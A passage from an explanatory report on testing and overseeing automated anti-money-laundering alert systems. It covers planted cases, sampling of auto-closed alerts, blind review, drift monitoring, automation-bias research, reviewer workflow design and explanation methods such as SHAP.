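Experienced reviewers might take some days to write a few dozen such cases, but they can reuse them after every update. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates already wants firms to test the whole process before and after launch, according to its *Automated Transaction Monitoring*. Starling introduced a regular programme of configuration tests after its failure and hired outsiders to test its screening. They found in November 2023 that customer screening was working effectively.

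Planted cases test only for the kinds of laundering that their writers can imagine. If a system catches 20 out of 20, that does not show that it catches all laundering, or 95% of it, because the invented cases are not a random sample of real crime. A vendor that knows the cases in advance can adjust the system to pass them, so the bank should keep some secret from the vendor. The bank also has to keep the fictional customers out of its live records, or someone may report one to the authorities.

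### Sampling what the software closed

To estimate how many alerts the software wrongly closes, the bank has to review some of the closed ones. Suppose the imaginary bank draws 300 of its 20,000 auto-closed alerts at random, and experienced reviewers find that none deserved escalation.

This result still allows for about 200 missed cases among the 20,000 closed alerts. If 1% of the closed alerts had deserved escalation, the chance of drawing 300 harmless ones would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. The bank can therefore say with 95% confidence that the true rate is no higher than about 1%. When a sample contains no bad cases, dividing three by the sample size gives the same limit.

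Lowering the limit to 0.1%, or 20 missed cases, takes a sample of about 3,000 alerts, all of them clean. The bank's review team decides about 320 alerts a day, so the small sample takes the whole team about one day and the large one more than nine.

Suppose the reviewers find three bad alerts among the 300. The best estimate is 1%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%, or roughly 40 to 580 missed cases. This interval comes from the exact Clopper-Pearson method. *Threshold tuning of transaction monitoring models* (Vis, 2022), a master's thesis supervised partly by Rabobank staff, compares this method with several others. Its limits are two-sided, so a validator who uses it on the clean sample will report an upper limit of 1.2% instead of 1%. A compliance officer who tells the board that "1% were wrong" should also give the range.

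All of this assumes that the re-examiners recognise every bad alert. If they recognise only 70%, the bank must divide its limit by 0.7, which raises it from 1% to about 1.4%, or 286 missed cases.

That correction can decide whether a system passes. The Dutch Banking Association gives 95% recall as an example target. Of the imaginary bank's 100,000 alerts, 5,000 deserve escalation. If the software closes at most 200 of those, at least 96% reach a reviewer and the system passes. If it may have closed 286, the guaranteed share drops to about 94%, and the bank can no longer say it meets the target. The calculation covers only customers whom a rule had already flagged.

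The Dutch Banking Association warns that sampled alerts often get a quicker review than ordinary ones, perhaps with no customer contact. In the building firm's case, an investigator discovered that paperwork was missing only by asking for it. A reviewer who cannot ask the customer may clear such a loan, or may escalate one that the customer could have explained. The bank can reduce the problem by fully investigating the doubtful cases in the sample, though this takes longer.

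Senior management should decide how many missed cases it will accept before anyone draws the sample, because if the estimate turns out to be 200, managers can easily persuade themselves that 200 is acceptable. European rules may also limit which alerts the software can close. In June 2026 the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA) proposed that firms use automatic closing only where automated analysis finds no sign of suspicious activity or other material risk, according to the law firm CMS's *AMLA publishes draft guidelines on ongoing monitoring under Article 26(5) AMLR*. Abbott Pugh (2026) reports in *AMLA wants firms to notice when ownership changes* that AMLA published its final guidelines on 2 December. Under wording like the draft's, a bank that closes the lowest-scoring fifth of its alerts would need evidence that a low score means there is nothing suspicious, and a sample is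 the obvious way to get it.

### Small groups and customers nobody flagged

A random sample can easily miss a problem that affects only one kind of alert. Suppose 400 of the 20,000 closed alerts concern trade invoices, and 40 of those deserved escalation. A random sample of 300 would contain about six invoice alerts, and more than half the time all six would be harmless.

To take a stratified sample, the bank divides the alerts into groups and draws from each. It might take 100 of the 400 invoice alerts and 200 of the other 19,600. It would then expect to find about ten bad invoice alerts, enough to show that something is wrong with that group.

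Because the bank deliberately examined a disproportionate number of invoice alerts, it has to estimate missed cases separately for each group. The estimate is 10% of the 400 invoice alerts, or 40 missed cases, and none among the rest. Applying the overall sample rate of 3.3% (ten bad alerts out of 300) to every alert would wrongly give 667. Examining only 200 alerts from the large group also raises the upper limit on its rate of bad alerts to 1.5%, which allows for almost 300 more missed cases.

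Reviewers may be better than data scientists at choosing the groups because they know which customers and payments have caused trouble. The Dutch Banking Association notes that a system covering many kinds of crime can perform well overall and still miss one kind. It asks banks to sort missed cases by type, which analysts have to do by hand because the model's explanation of a very low score is of little use.

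Customers who never triggered an alert are much harder to test. Laundering is so rare among ordinary payments that a random sample would have to be very large to include any. In the synthetic data that Nahimana and Gaba used, where one transaction in a thousand was laundering, a sample of 300 would usually contain none. Banks whose models issue alerts directly therefore tend to examine customers who scored just below the cut-off, a method called below-the-line sampling, and then extrapolate to lower scores.

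Below-the-line sampling is good for deciding whether the cut-off is in the right place. Vis tested several ways of finding a suitable cut-off on synthetic data, and bisection, which repeatedly halves the range of candidates, needed the fewest reviews. With 20 candidates, a bank would need about five samples instead of as many as 20.

But if a model has learned to treat invoice fraud as harmless, it will score that fraud close to zero, far below the cases anyone examines. The extrapolation then fails, because it assumes that suspicious cases get steadily rarer as scores fall. A bank should also examine some cases with the very lowest scores, chosen at random or because a reviewer, a news report or the police gave a reason to look there. These cases cannot produce a reliable rate, but they may reveal a type of crime that the model misses.

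### Blind reviews and disagreement

Reviewers who can see that the software or a colleague closed an alert may be inclined to agree. A blind second review guards against this by hiding the score and the first decision, so that reviewers see only the evidence. Preferably, the sampled alerts are also mixed into the normal queue so that reviewers don't know which ones are tests. Blind review doubles the work on every sampled alert.

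The bank can use the same queue to estimate what share of bad alerts its re-examiners recognise. If it mixes in 20 planted cases and they escalate 14, the estimate is 70%. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 46% to 88%, and planted cases may be easier or harder to recognise than real ones. Using this rough estimate to correct for missed alerts is still better than assuming that experienced staff never miss any.

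Agreement between two reviewers is easy to overrate when few alerts deserve escalation. Suppose two reviewers independently examine the same 300 alerts and each escalates 15, but only five of those are the same. They agree on 280 of the 300 alerts, or 93%, but on only five of the 25 that at least one of them escalated.

Statisticians correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Two reviewers who each escalated 5% of alerts at random would agree 90.5% of the time. The two reviewers here agreed 93.3% of the time, which is about 30% of the way from chance to perfect agreement, so their kappa is about 0.3. A report for the board could leave out kappa and give the five out of 25.

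Low agreement may be due to the reviewers or to vague instructions from the bank. When the FCA reviewed six British digital banks in 2021, it found inconsistent or inadequate reasons for dismissing alerts, according to the Starling notice. The two reviewers should discuss the 20 alerts they disagree about and settle them with a more experienced colleague. Doing this also improves the instructions.

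High agreement does not prove that the decisions are right. Two people who took the same training course may both miss a type of fraud that the course didn't cover. Someone from another team, or from outside the bank, is more likely to notice it.

### Past decisions as the answer key

Every test so far depends on someone's judgement of what deserved escalation, because banks seldom learn the true outcomes. Vis notes that testing a monitoring model against those outcomes can be difficult or even impossible.

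Suppose that over several years 100 alerts at the imaginary bank involved invoice fraud, and reviewers escalated 20 of them and recorded the other 80 as harmless. A model trained on those records will repeat the reviewers' mistakes. Testing it on held-back alerts won't reveal this, because they have the same wrong labels. If the model closes an alert about a fraudulent invoice that a reviewer also closed, that counts as a correct answer. The model could miss most of the fraud, yet its measured recall would be excellent if it matched nearly all the reviewers' escalations.

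Once the model is in use, the error can reinforce itself. The software closes the invoice alerts without a reviewer seeing them, so nobody has a chance to correct the labels. If the bank later retrains the model and treats its auto-closed alerts as harmless, the model learns from its own decisions. The Dutch Banking Association describes the same kind of loop for bias against groups of customers.

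Filed reports or dropped customers would not necessarily be more accurate training labels, according to the Dutch Banking Association. Banks file some reports defensively, drop customers for many reasons, and keep some suspicious customers.

Information from outside the bank is more independent than its internal labels. A court order for a customer's records, or a fraud victim's complaint, can show that an alert the bank closed was serious. Staff should trace each such case back through the system to find out whether the data arrived, whether a rule or score flagged it, and who or what closed the alert. Even one case can expose a fault that doesn't show up in thousands of internal labels, although there are too few cases to train a model on, and they reflect whatever the police happened to be investigating.

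The most useful remedy may be to stop the software from closing every alert below the cut-off. The imaginary bank could send a random one in 50 of those alerts to reviewers as ordinary work, without marking them. That would be 400 a year, little more than a day's work for the team. Reviewers would investigate these alerts normally instead of giving them a quick second look, and the bank could use the results to estimate how many cases the software misses and to label new training data for the next version. The results would still reflect the reviewers' blind spots, so sending them more invoice fraud won't help if nobody at the bank can recognise it.

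### Performance over time

A model that passes every test in January may perform much worse by December because customers change how they pay, criminals change their methods, and vendors release updates. Developers call this gradual loss of performance "model drift." They call changes in the incoming data "data drift," which may or may not harm performance.

Small samples are poor at detecting a rise in the share of bad alerts among those the software closes. Suppose that share doubles from 0.5% to 1%. A quarterly sample of 300 closed alerts would contain one or two bad ones before the change and about three afterwards. Chance could easily produce that difference, so the bank could go a year without noticing the change.

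The alerts that reviewers handle every day are far more numerous. Reviewers at the imaginary bank should escalate about 400 a month, and chance alone would rarely move that number by more than 40, so a fall to 300 needs explaining. The model may have deteriorated, or a new team coordinator may have told everyone to work faster. A blind second review of alerts from before and after the fall could help show which happened.

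A shift in the distribution of scores is another warning, and the Population Stability Index measures its size. For each band of scores, the validator subtracts the old share of alerts from the new share, multiplies the difference by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old one, and adds up the results. Suppose 20% of alerts scored below the cut-off at launch and 35% do now. With two bands, below and above the cut-off, the index is 0.084 + 0.031, or about 0.12. Validators normally use about ten bands.

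A common rule of thumb is that an index above 0.1 is worth investigating and one above 0.25 is a large shift. The Dutch Banking Association says the limits should suit the data, and it treats a breach as a reason to investigate, not as proof of a fault. Reviewers might notice this shift without any index, since their queue would shrink from about 320 alerts a day to 260.

Neither method helps much with detecting a new type of crime that gets low scores from the start, because the escalations and the scores would both look normal. Repeating the planted cases, and adding new ones as reviewers hear of new criminal methods, covers some of that gap. The team should also repeat them after every vendor update.

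The same question becomes more pressing when a bank replaces an old system. The Dutch Banking Association considers it unrealistic to demand that a new model catch every case the old rules caught, and it does not regard running both systems side by side as a standard requirement. It wants banks to show a net improvement, overall and for each type of crime. That is reasonable, though the association represents the banks that would have to pay to run both. Running both for a few months would give compliance staff a list, which they could read for themselves, of the reports that the new model would have missed.

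### Who does what, and what to ask

Reviewers can do more of this work than their job descriptions suggest, but someone else usually has to arrange it, because a reviewer cannot order a sample of closed alerts or get the daily counts alone.

| Check | What reviewers can do | What needs a validator or other specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Data completeness | Trace individual payments from statements into the system | Make sure that the counts cover every source and every scenario |
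| Known and planted cases | Write realistic cases and look for the alerts | Run them safely and keep them out of the training data |
| Closed and unflagged activity | Re-examine cases and suggest groups to sample | Draw the sample, weight the results and calculate the range |
| Blind second reviews | Decide without seeing the first decision, then discuss differences | Hide the earlier decisions and correct agreement for chance |
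| Change over time | Report scores that look wrong and a queue that suddenly changes | Separate changes in the model from changes in customers or staff |

The validator's part is mostly design and arithmetic, and a non-specialist can question both. The same questions suit a vendor.

- How many transactions did the bank process yesterday, and how many did each scenario examine? If nobody can produce the two numbers, the other answers can wait.
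- What does "accurate" mean here? At the imaginary bank, a program that closed all 100,000 alerts would be right 95% of the time. Another popular measure, the area under the ROC curve, can also look deceptively high when suspicious cases are rare. The bank needs precision and recall at the cut-off it actually uses.
- Whose decisions counted as correct, and from which years? A vendor may have trained its model on another bank's customers.
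- How many suspicious cases does the recall figure rest on? A recall of 95% based on 20 cases means that the model missed one.
- Which types of crime had too few examples to test?
- What has changed since the last test, and can the bank run its own planted cases before the next update goes live?
- What result would make you recommend switching off automatic closing? The validator should be able to name one in advance.

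A vendor may refuse to answer some of these questions, citing confidentiality. The bank can still count its records, plant its own cases and sample the closed alerts, using its own data. Even if the results are good, the bank should understand the system it bought. The Joint Money Laundering Steering Group, a British industry body, advises firms to understand how an automated system works and why it issues its alerts, since a regulator may ask (JMLSG, 2021). The FCA considers this guidance when it judges a firm's controls.

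## Arranging the review so that people catch the system's mistakes

A European bank tried the same scoring model in two arrangements. When the bank switched from one to the other, responsibility for closed alerts moved to a different group of staff. *Machine Learning in Transaction Monitoring* (Gerlings and Constantiou, 2022) describes the project, drawing on 23 interviews from August 2020 to August 2021. The bank kept its 70 to 100 monitoring rules, and the model scored alerts from some of the simpler ones on a scale of 1 to 100.

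In one arrangement, the software closed the lowest-scoring alerts without showing them to reviewers, which cut the reviewers' work by about 20%. The developers and data scientists answered for these closures, and one data scientist said, "It doesn't really matter whether investigators understand it or not." A dedicated team checked the closures.

In the other arrangement the software closed nothing. It labelled each alert high, medium or low priority, and both coordinators and reviewers could see the label. Reviewers now made every decision to close, so they also answered for the bad ones, although they knew no more about the model than before. (The law holds the bank responsible under either arrangement.)

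A score alone could not satisfy auditors. Internal auditors and the supervisor picked out single alerts and asked why the bank had closed them. Reviewers wrote down their reasons when they closed an alert, but when the software closed one, the file contained only the alert's score. An auditor could see from a score of 4 that the model had ranked the alert low, but not whether anything explained the customer's unusual loan. Coordinators, who answered for all the alerts from a country, also needed those reasons. A data scientist admitted that the bank might never fully explain why the model closed some alerts and left others open.

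Reviewers said the priority label swayed them. One said that it "influences me quite a bit", and another worried that it would bias a reviewer's own decision. A coordinator who did not know what the scores meant still objected to losing them, because they helped in deciding which alerts to send out first. Gerlings and Constantiou suggest that the bank either hide the score from reviewers or explain it better. They didn't measure whether the label made decisions worse, and most experiments that have measured such effects come from other fields.

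### How often people correct a wrong recommendation

*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students did a simulated flying task with 100 events that needed a response. Half the students had a computer aid that prompted them, and the others had only their instruments. The aid gave no prompt for six of the events, and students who had it missed 2.4 of those six on average, compared with 0.2 for students without it. The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students followed almost four of them, although they knew the instruments were always right.

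Even so, students gave more correct responses overall with the aid (89) than without it (84). A bank that looked only at totals would keep such an aid and might never notice the new kind of mistake. The missing prompt is more worrying for transaction monitoring, because a low score on a launderer's alert has much the same effect.

A tool that highlights two odd payments in an account may make a reviewer less likely to find a third. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (2021) reports a similar effect among experts marking medical terms in clinical notes. Among compound terms that took some effort to find, experts without automated suggestions found a median of 64%, and those with suggestions found a median of 31%.

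Experience only partly protects reviewers from following a system's mistakes. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

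The most encouraging evidence comes from real child welfare decisions in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. In August 2016 the county introduced a tool that scored reports of possible abuse or neglect from 1 to 20, to help call workers decide which to investigate. A technical fault then made some of the scores wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions, using data on 11,802 reports.

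Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher, and only about 30% of the others. The workers seem to have noticed a real difference, because after an investigation the county offered services in more than half of the cases that had been scored too low, compared with 15% of the rest.

Workers were less successful with scores that were too high. At the top of the scale, a worker needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate. Workers investigated 66% of all the cases in this group, and 57% of those that the fault had wrongly put there. That is a real difference, but they still went along with the majority of the mistaken flags. (Some of those investigations may have been justified, since the score was only one of the things that mattered.)

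De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons why workers caught so much. Workers had learned the job before the tool existed, and they had the time and access to listen to the call and open the original records, which the fault had not affected. A bank's reviewers have the same access only if their screens draw on the account history itself, because a reviewer who sees only the fields the model used will see the same wrong data.

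In the study, the correct score was the one the model would have given with the right inputs. The workers therefore caught a data fault, and reviewers could perhaps catch a similar one. Invoice fraud that reviewers taught the model to ignore would be much harder to catch, because the original records would look harmless to the reviewers too.

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre got less comforting results in an experiment reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). The researchers recruited 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant saw 12 pairs of applicants for a loan or a job and chose one applicant from each pair. Some worked alone, some had advice from an AI system that took gender and nationality into account, and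 some had advice from one that ignored both. The researchers told those with AI advice which kind of system they had.

Participants followed the discriminatory system as readily as the fair one. Without AI they tended to favour women, and with the discriminatory system they favoured men. But they didn't follow either system closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always taking the advice. Because the professionals didn't scrutinise bad advice enough and also gave too little weight to good advice, it is hard to say whether a bank should urge its reviewers to trust the model more or less.

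In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for guidance on when to override the AI's recommendations. According to the EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the work, human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination.

In newer experiments, the direction of the error also mattered. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong. A list beside it showed which answers were correct, so any teacher could work out the right mark. When the right mark was 8, teachers gave final marks 22% further from it if they believed that an AI, rather than a colleague, had given the 5. When the right mark was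 2, the source made no clear difference. The 22% comes from a regression, and the raw averages are closer, at about 1.6 marks off for the AI group and 1.4 for the colleague group. The difference between the groups is less striking than the size of both errors, given that the teachers had the correct answers in front of them.

Results also vary widely between professions. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small pilot study of mostly nurses, participants accepted half the wrong recommendations even though they trusted them less than the right ones. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied on AI very little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise describes automation bias as varying with the task, the interface and accountability. Nobody seems to have run a comparable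 experiment on alert reviewers, so a bank can't assume its staff resemble the Allegheny call workers.

### Making reviewers explain themselves

In 2000 Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested whether accountability reduces these errors. Students who had to answer for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions. *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports a similar benefit among 52 students who identified targets in simulated combat with an aid that was right 60% or 80% of the time. The less reliable aid led to more errors, except among students whom the researchers held accountable.

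Accountability has had less clear effects on professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed accountability on pilots during simulated flights in a computerised cockpit and found no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors. But that finding came from a later analysis of the data, and careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a hiring experiment in which reminding people that the final decision was theirs did not help either.

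These results may differ because people respond more to the prospect of a conversation than to a statement of duty. *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) cites a review of the wider research in which accountability worked best when people learned of it before they decided and did not know the audience. Most of the experiments are short, so how long the effect lasts is unknown.

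Suppose the imaginary bank's 320 alerts a day are split evenly among 16 reviewers, 20 each. Somebody from outside the team could ask each reviewer to talk through two randomly chosen files a month. The bank could afford these 384 conversations a year, and every reviewer would know in advance that any file might come up. Adding a line about "responsibility for alert quality" to the job description would probably achieve almost nothing.

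Under pressure, reviewers can protect themselves by disagreeing with the system too often. In *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025), participants had help from an AI that they knew was right 85% of the time. When the experimenter made them more concerned about how they looked to others, they followed the AI 4.5 percentage points less often, and their accuracy fell by 2.7 points. They had replaced the AI's answers with their own, which were right about a quarter of the time. At a bank, a nervous reviewer can escalate every doubtful alert, which leaves more work for the investigators. The conversations should therefore cover needless escalations as well as careless closures.

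Financial incentives are an unreliable substitute for a well-arranged review. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) found that a performance bonus had no consistent effect on how well 2,784 people checked AI suggestions. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) found that dynamic incentives reduced reliance on wrong advice, while static ones led participants to game the reward.

### Rare cases and closure quotas

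People also miss things more often when those things are rare. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues reported in *Nature* that volunteers searching simulated baggage scans missed 7% of targets when half the scans contained one, but 30% when only one scan in a hundred did. The volunteers missed more of the rare targets because they had learned that a scan almost never contained one, so they stopped looking sooner.

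About one in sixteen of the alerts that the imaginary bank's reviewers see deserves escalation. If a reviewer also had to approve each of the 20,000 closures that the bank's software proposes, and 200 of them were wrong, the reviewer would see one bad closure in a hundred. Planted cases, which a bank may already use to test its software, would make serious alerts less rare. Airports insert images of fake weapons into baggage scans partly for this reason.

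Quotas make agreement even more attractive, because closing an alert takes a short comment, while escalating one means writing up the suspicion for an investigator. Beck and colleagues tested this kind of imbalance by asking participants to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants who had to supply the right figure whenever they rejected one made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures than the others. A reviewer with 20 alerts to clear by five o'clock has a stronger reason to do the same.

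Coordinators at the bank in Gerlings and Constantiou's study tracked how many alerts each reviewer closed and escalated. These counts are useful for planning, but as individual targets they reward whoever closes alerts fastest. A bank that wants targets could at least give reviewers credit for the time an escalation takes.

Automatic closing can also make a daily quota harder to meet, even if the number stays the same. Suppose a reviewer's 20 alerts take 24 minutes each on average, which fills an eight-hour day, but the easiest fifth take only ten minutes each. Once the software closes the easy ones, the rest average 27.5 minutes, and 20 of them take more than nine hours. Unless the coordinator lowers the target to 17, reviewers will have to spend less time on each alert, and an obvious way to do that is to spend less time on the account history.

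### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies. They assume that a person can recognise a bad recommendation and correct it. Green argues that most of the evidence contradicts this, so the person provides little protection. The requirement then does harm, because an agency can adopt a faulty or controversial system and point to the person as the safeguard. When the system fails, the front-line worker takes the blame, as in Elish's moral crumple zone.

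Green would shift the burden of proof to the agency. It would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, then show evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. It would have to submit both for public review before using the system. More recently, Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, complains that keeping a person in the loop is becoming the default answer in American policy on government AI.

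The imaginary bank shows how the argument could apply outside government. If a reviewer approves each of the 20,000 proposed closures in one minute, the job takes 333 hours a year. Properly investigating a random 400 of them, at 24 minutes each, takes 160 hours, about half the time, and produces an estimate of how many closures are wrong. The approvals sound safer because the bank can tell its supervisor that a person checked every closure, but they don't provide that estimate.

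People do sometimes catch the system's errors. Many of the wrong scores in Allegheny County were close to the right ones, but a fully automatic system would have acted on the seriously wrong ones too. De-Arteaga and colleagues conclude that workers' freedom to disagree reduced the damage. Defenders of oversight can add that, besides checking the score, a reviewer has to notice when an explanation makes no sense, ask for paperwork and account for the decision afterwards. Some laws also require human involvement whatever the experiments show, so banks need to make it work as well as they can.

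These replies don't refute most of Green's argument, because Green wants evidence before anyone relies on a reviewer. That doesn't mean removing reviewers would be safer. The Allegheny result shows that oversight can work under good conditions, and a bank that cites it ought to check whether its own reviewers have the time, records and skill that the call workers had. Green's demand for public review is harder to apply to banks, because publishing their monitoring methods would help launderers avoid them, but a supervisor could examine the evidence in private.

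### Choosing how reviewers work with the score

Hiding the score from reviewers is easy, and the interviews at the European bank give a reason to try it. Coordinators can still use the score to order the queue, but they should shuffle each day's batch, because reviewers could infer the scores if the most suspicious alerts always arrived first. Hiding the score also removes a hint that may be useful. One coordinator in the study thought that knowing why a score was high could direct a reviewer to the problem.

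A bank can keep some of that benefit by having reviewers record a decision before the score appears. In a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, designs that made people think before accepting advice, including one that asked for their own answer first, reduced reliance on wrong advice, but participants liked the most effective designs least. An extra minute per alert would take more than five hours a day at the imaginary bank, about two-thirds of one reviewer's time. The bank would learn when reviewers' decisions differ from the model's scores, and it could send a colleague any alert that the reviewer wanted to close but the model scored highly. This won't catch invoice fraud that the reviewer considers harmless and the model scores low.

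If reviewers can see the score, the bank should make agreeing with it take as much effort as disagreeing. Many systems ask for a reason only when a reviewer overrides the recommendation, which recreates the imbalance that Beck and colleagues tested. If the bank also requires a reason for agreeing, the reason should name a fact, such as the contract that explains a large payment. "Reviewed, no concerns" would fit any file, and reviewers will paste it if the software lets them. Skitka's second experiment suggests that reminders alone do little. Neither putting the word "Verify" beside each instruction nor telling students that they must verify reduced errors. The bank can also balance the effort by letting reviewers escalate with a two-line note and leaving the write-up to the investigator.

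Adding a second person does not automatically help. Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 pairs in which both students were responsible for monitoring the same display. The pairs made no fewer errors. A blind second review is more likely to catch mistakes, though a bank could do it only for a random share of alerts and the riskiest closures.

A bank should require a supervisor's approval to close a high-scoring alert, which is the more dangerous decision, but let reviewers escalate any alert without approval. Allegheny County had a similar rule, requiring approval to drop a high-scoring case but not to investigate a low-scoring one. Requiring approval to escalate low-scoring alerts instead would save investigators' time, but it would discourage reviewers from correcting the model's most serious mistakes, which are low scores for alerts that should be investigated.

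The evidence on time limits is mixed. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies in which time pressure may have increased reliance on automated advice, but according to *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI, the effect may depend on the task. Reporting deadlines rule out unlimited review time. A sensible compromise is to set a deadline for the whole queue but not for individual alerts, and to have a coordinator who can move work between reviewers. This requires some spare capacity, which managers tend to regard as waste when workloads are normal.

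Reviewers also need a way to stop the system, because correcting single cases doesn't repair it. The Allegheny call workers compensated for many wrong scores without detecting the fault behind them. Somebody should be responsible for looking for patterns in overrides, and a reviewer who sees the same mistake several times should be able to have automatic closing suspended for that kind of alert until a validator has looked at it. A narrow suspension adds little work. For the imaginary bank's 400 trade invoice alerts, it would add little more than a day's work for the team over a year. Some suspensions will turn out to be false alarms, and if managers punish a reviewer for the first one, they are unlikely to hear about the next fault.

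### What an override rate can show

How often reviewers override the system proves very little about whether people are really deciding, though banks often report it as proof. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations to close or escalate, of which 30 are wrong, and two reviewers each override 30. One reads the files carefully and is right 24 times, while the other picks alerts at random and is right about once, because only 3% of the recommendations are wrong.

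| Reviewer | Overrides | Wrong recommendations corrected | Good recommendations overturned | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the files | 30 | 24 | 6 | 12 |
| Chooses at random | 30 | about 1 | about 29 | about 58 |
| Always agrees | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

Both reviewers who override do so 3% of the time, which matches the system's true error rate, but one removes more than half of the errors and the other nearly doubles them. A manager looking at override rates would worry about the reviewer who always agrees, even though that reviewer does better than the one who overrides at random.

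To tell them apart, the bank needs to know which overrides were right. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends that clinics record the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, then count changes from right to wrong as well as from wrong to right. Compliance teams could do the same where reviewers decide before seeing the score. If reviewers see the score from the start, the bank can't tell whether a reviewer who agreed with it was persuaded by it or would have made the same decision anyway.

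The bank rarely learns the true answer, so experienced colleagues would have to judge the overrides blind. This is an efficient use of their time. In the example, checking each reviewer's 30 overrides would reveal 24 good ones for the careful reviewer and about one for the random reviewer. Checking agreements is much slower. The careful reviewer's 970 agreements contain six errors and the random reviewer's contain about 29, so a sample of 100 from each would on average turn up fewer than one error for the careful reviewer and about three for the random reviewer.

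If a reviewer never overrides the system, the bank has only agreements to check. It can test that reviewer by attaching wrong recommendations to planted cases, such as a low priority label for the fictional building firm, and counting how many the reviewer corrects. The bank should tell staff beforehand that it does this, and it should never put a false label on a real customer's alert. Some planted cases should carry correct recommendations, or reviewers who recognise a planted case will learn to reject its recommendation.

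## What explanation tools tell reviewers, and whether decisions improve

A reviewer who sees only a high score for the building firm doesn't know whether to look first at the loan or the cash. Auditors at the European bank had a similar problem with alerts the software had closed, because the file contained only a score. Developers can add reasons to a score in several ways.

| Kind of explanation | What a reviewer might see for the building firm |
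|---|---|
| Reason codes | Unusual cash, then new counterparty, in order of importance |
| Feature attribution | Unusual cash +0.325, new counterparty +0.225 |
| Similar past cases | Three earlier alerts about small builders, two of which reviewers escalated |
| Counterfactual | With cash withdrawals below €15,000, the score would have been under the cut-off |
| Readable model | The complete points table that produced the score |

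Reason codes come from credit scoring, where lenders list the main factors behind a refusal. According to *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019), reason codes and counterfactuals both highlight a few of a model's inputs. These explanations appeal to firms because firms can use a model of any complexity and keep most of it secret.

Similar past cases are probably the easiest explanation to understand, but the closest matches to a new invoice fraud may be earlier frauds that reviewers wrongly closed.

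Counterfactuals suit rejected applicants better than reviewers, because an applicant can earn more and reapply, while nobody can change the building firm's past withdrawals. But they have had disappointing results even for applicants. In *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025) asked people to choose courses for students whose internship applications had failed. Reason codes led to as many successful reapplications as counterfactuals did, and to quicker ones when the algorithm's advice clashed with the course timetable, which it didn't take into account. Adding numbers to the reason codes didn't significantly improve results. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) describes a loan experiment in which people who saw counterfactuals reported understanding the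 screen less well.

Validators may get more use out of counterfactual explanations. A reviewer who keeps altering a planted case until the alert disappears is finding a counterfactual by hand.

### Dividing a score among its inputs

The best-known attribution tool is SHAP (Shapley Additive Explanations), which *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) describes as widely adopted in credit risk and anti-money-laundering work. SHAP uses a formula that Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s for dividing a group's winnings among its members.

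Suppose a model has only two inputs, unusual cash and a new counterparty. It gives a score of 0.05 with neither, 0.20 with unusual cash alone, 0.10 with a new counterparty alone, and 0.60 with both. The building firm has both, so its score is 0.55 higher than it would be with neither. The share of that rise credited to the cash depends on which input is added first. Adding the cash first raises the score by 0.15, from 0.05 to 0.20, while adding it second raises the score by 0.50, from 0.10 to 0.60.

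Shapley's solution is to average over the possible orders:

- Unusual cash: (0.15 + 0.50) ÷ 2 = 0.325
- New counterparty: (0.05 + 0.40) ÷ 2 = 0.225

The two shares add up to 0.55. For any number of inputs, the share of input *i* is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here *n* is the number of inputs, and the sum runs over every group *S* that leaves out input *i*. v(S) is the score when the model is given only the inputs in *S*, so the second bracket is the amount input *i* adds to the score when it joins the group. The first bracket is the proportion of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before input *i*, which is always one half when there are two inputs.

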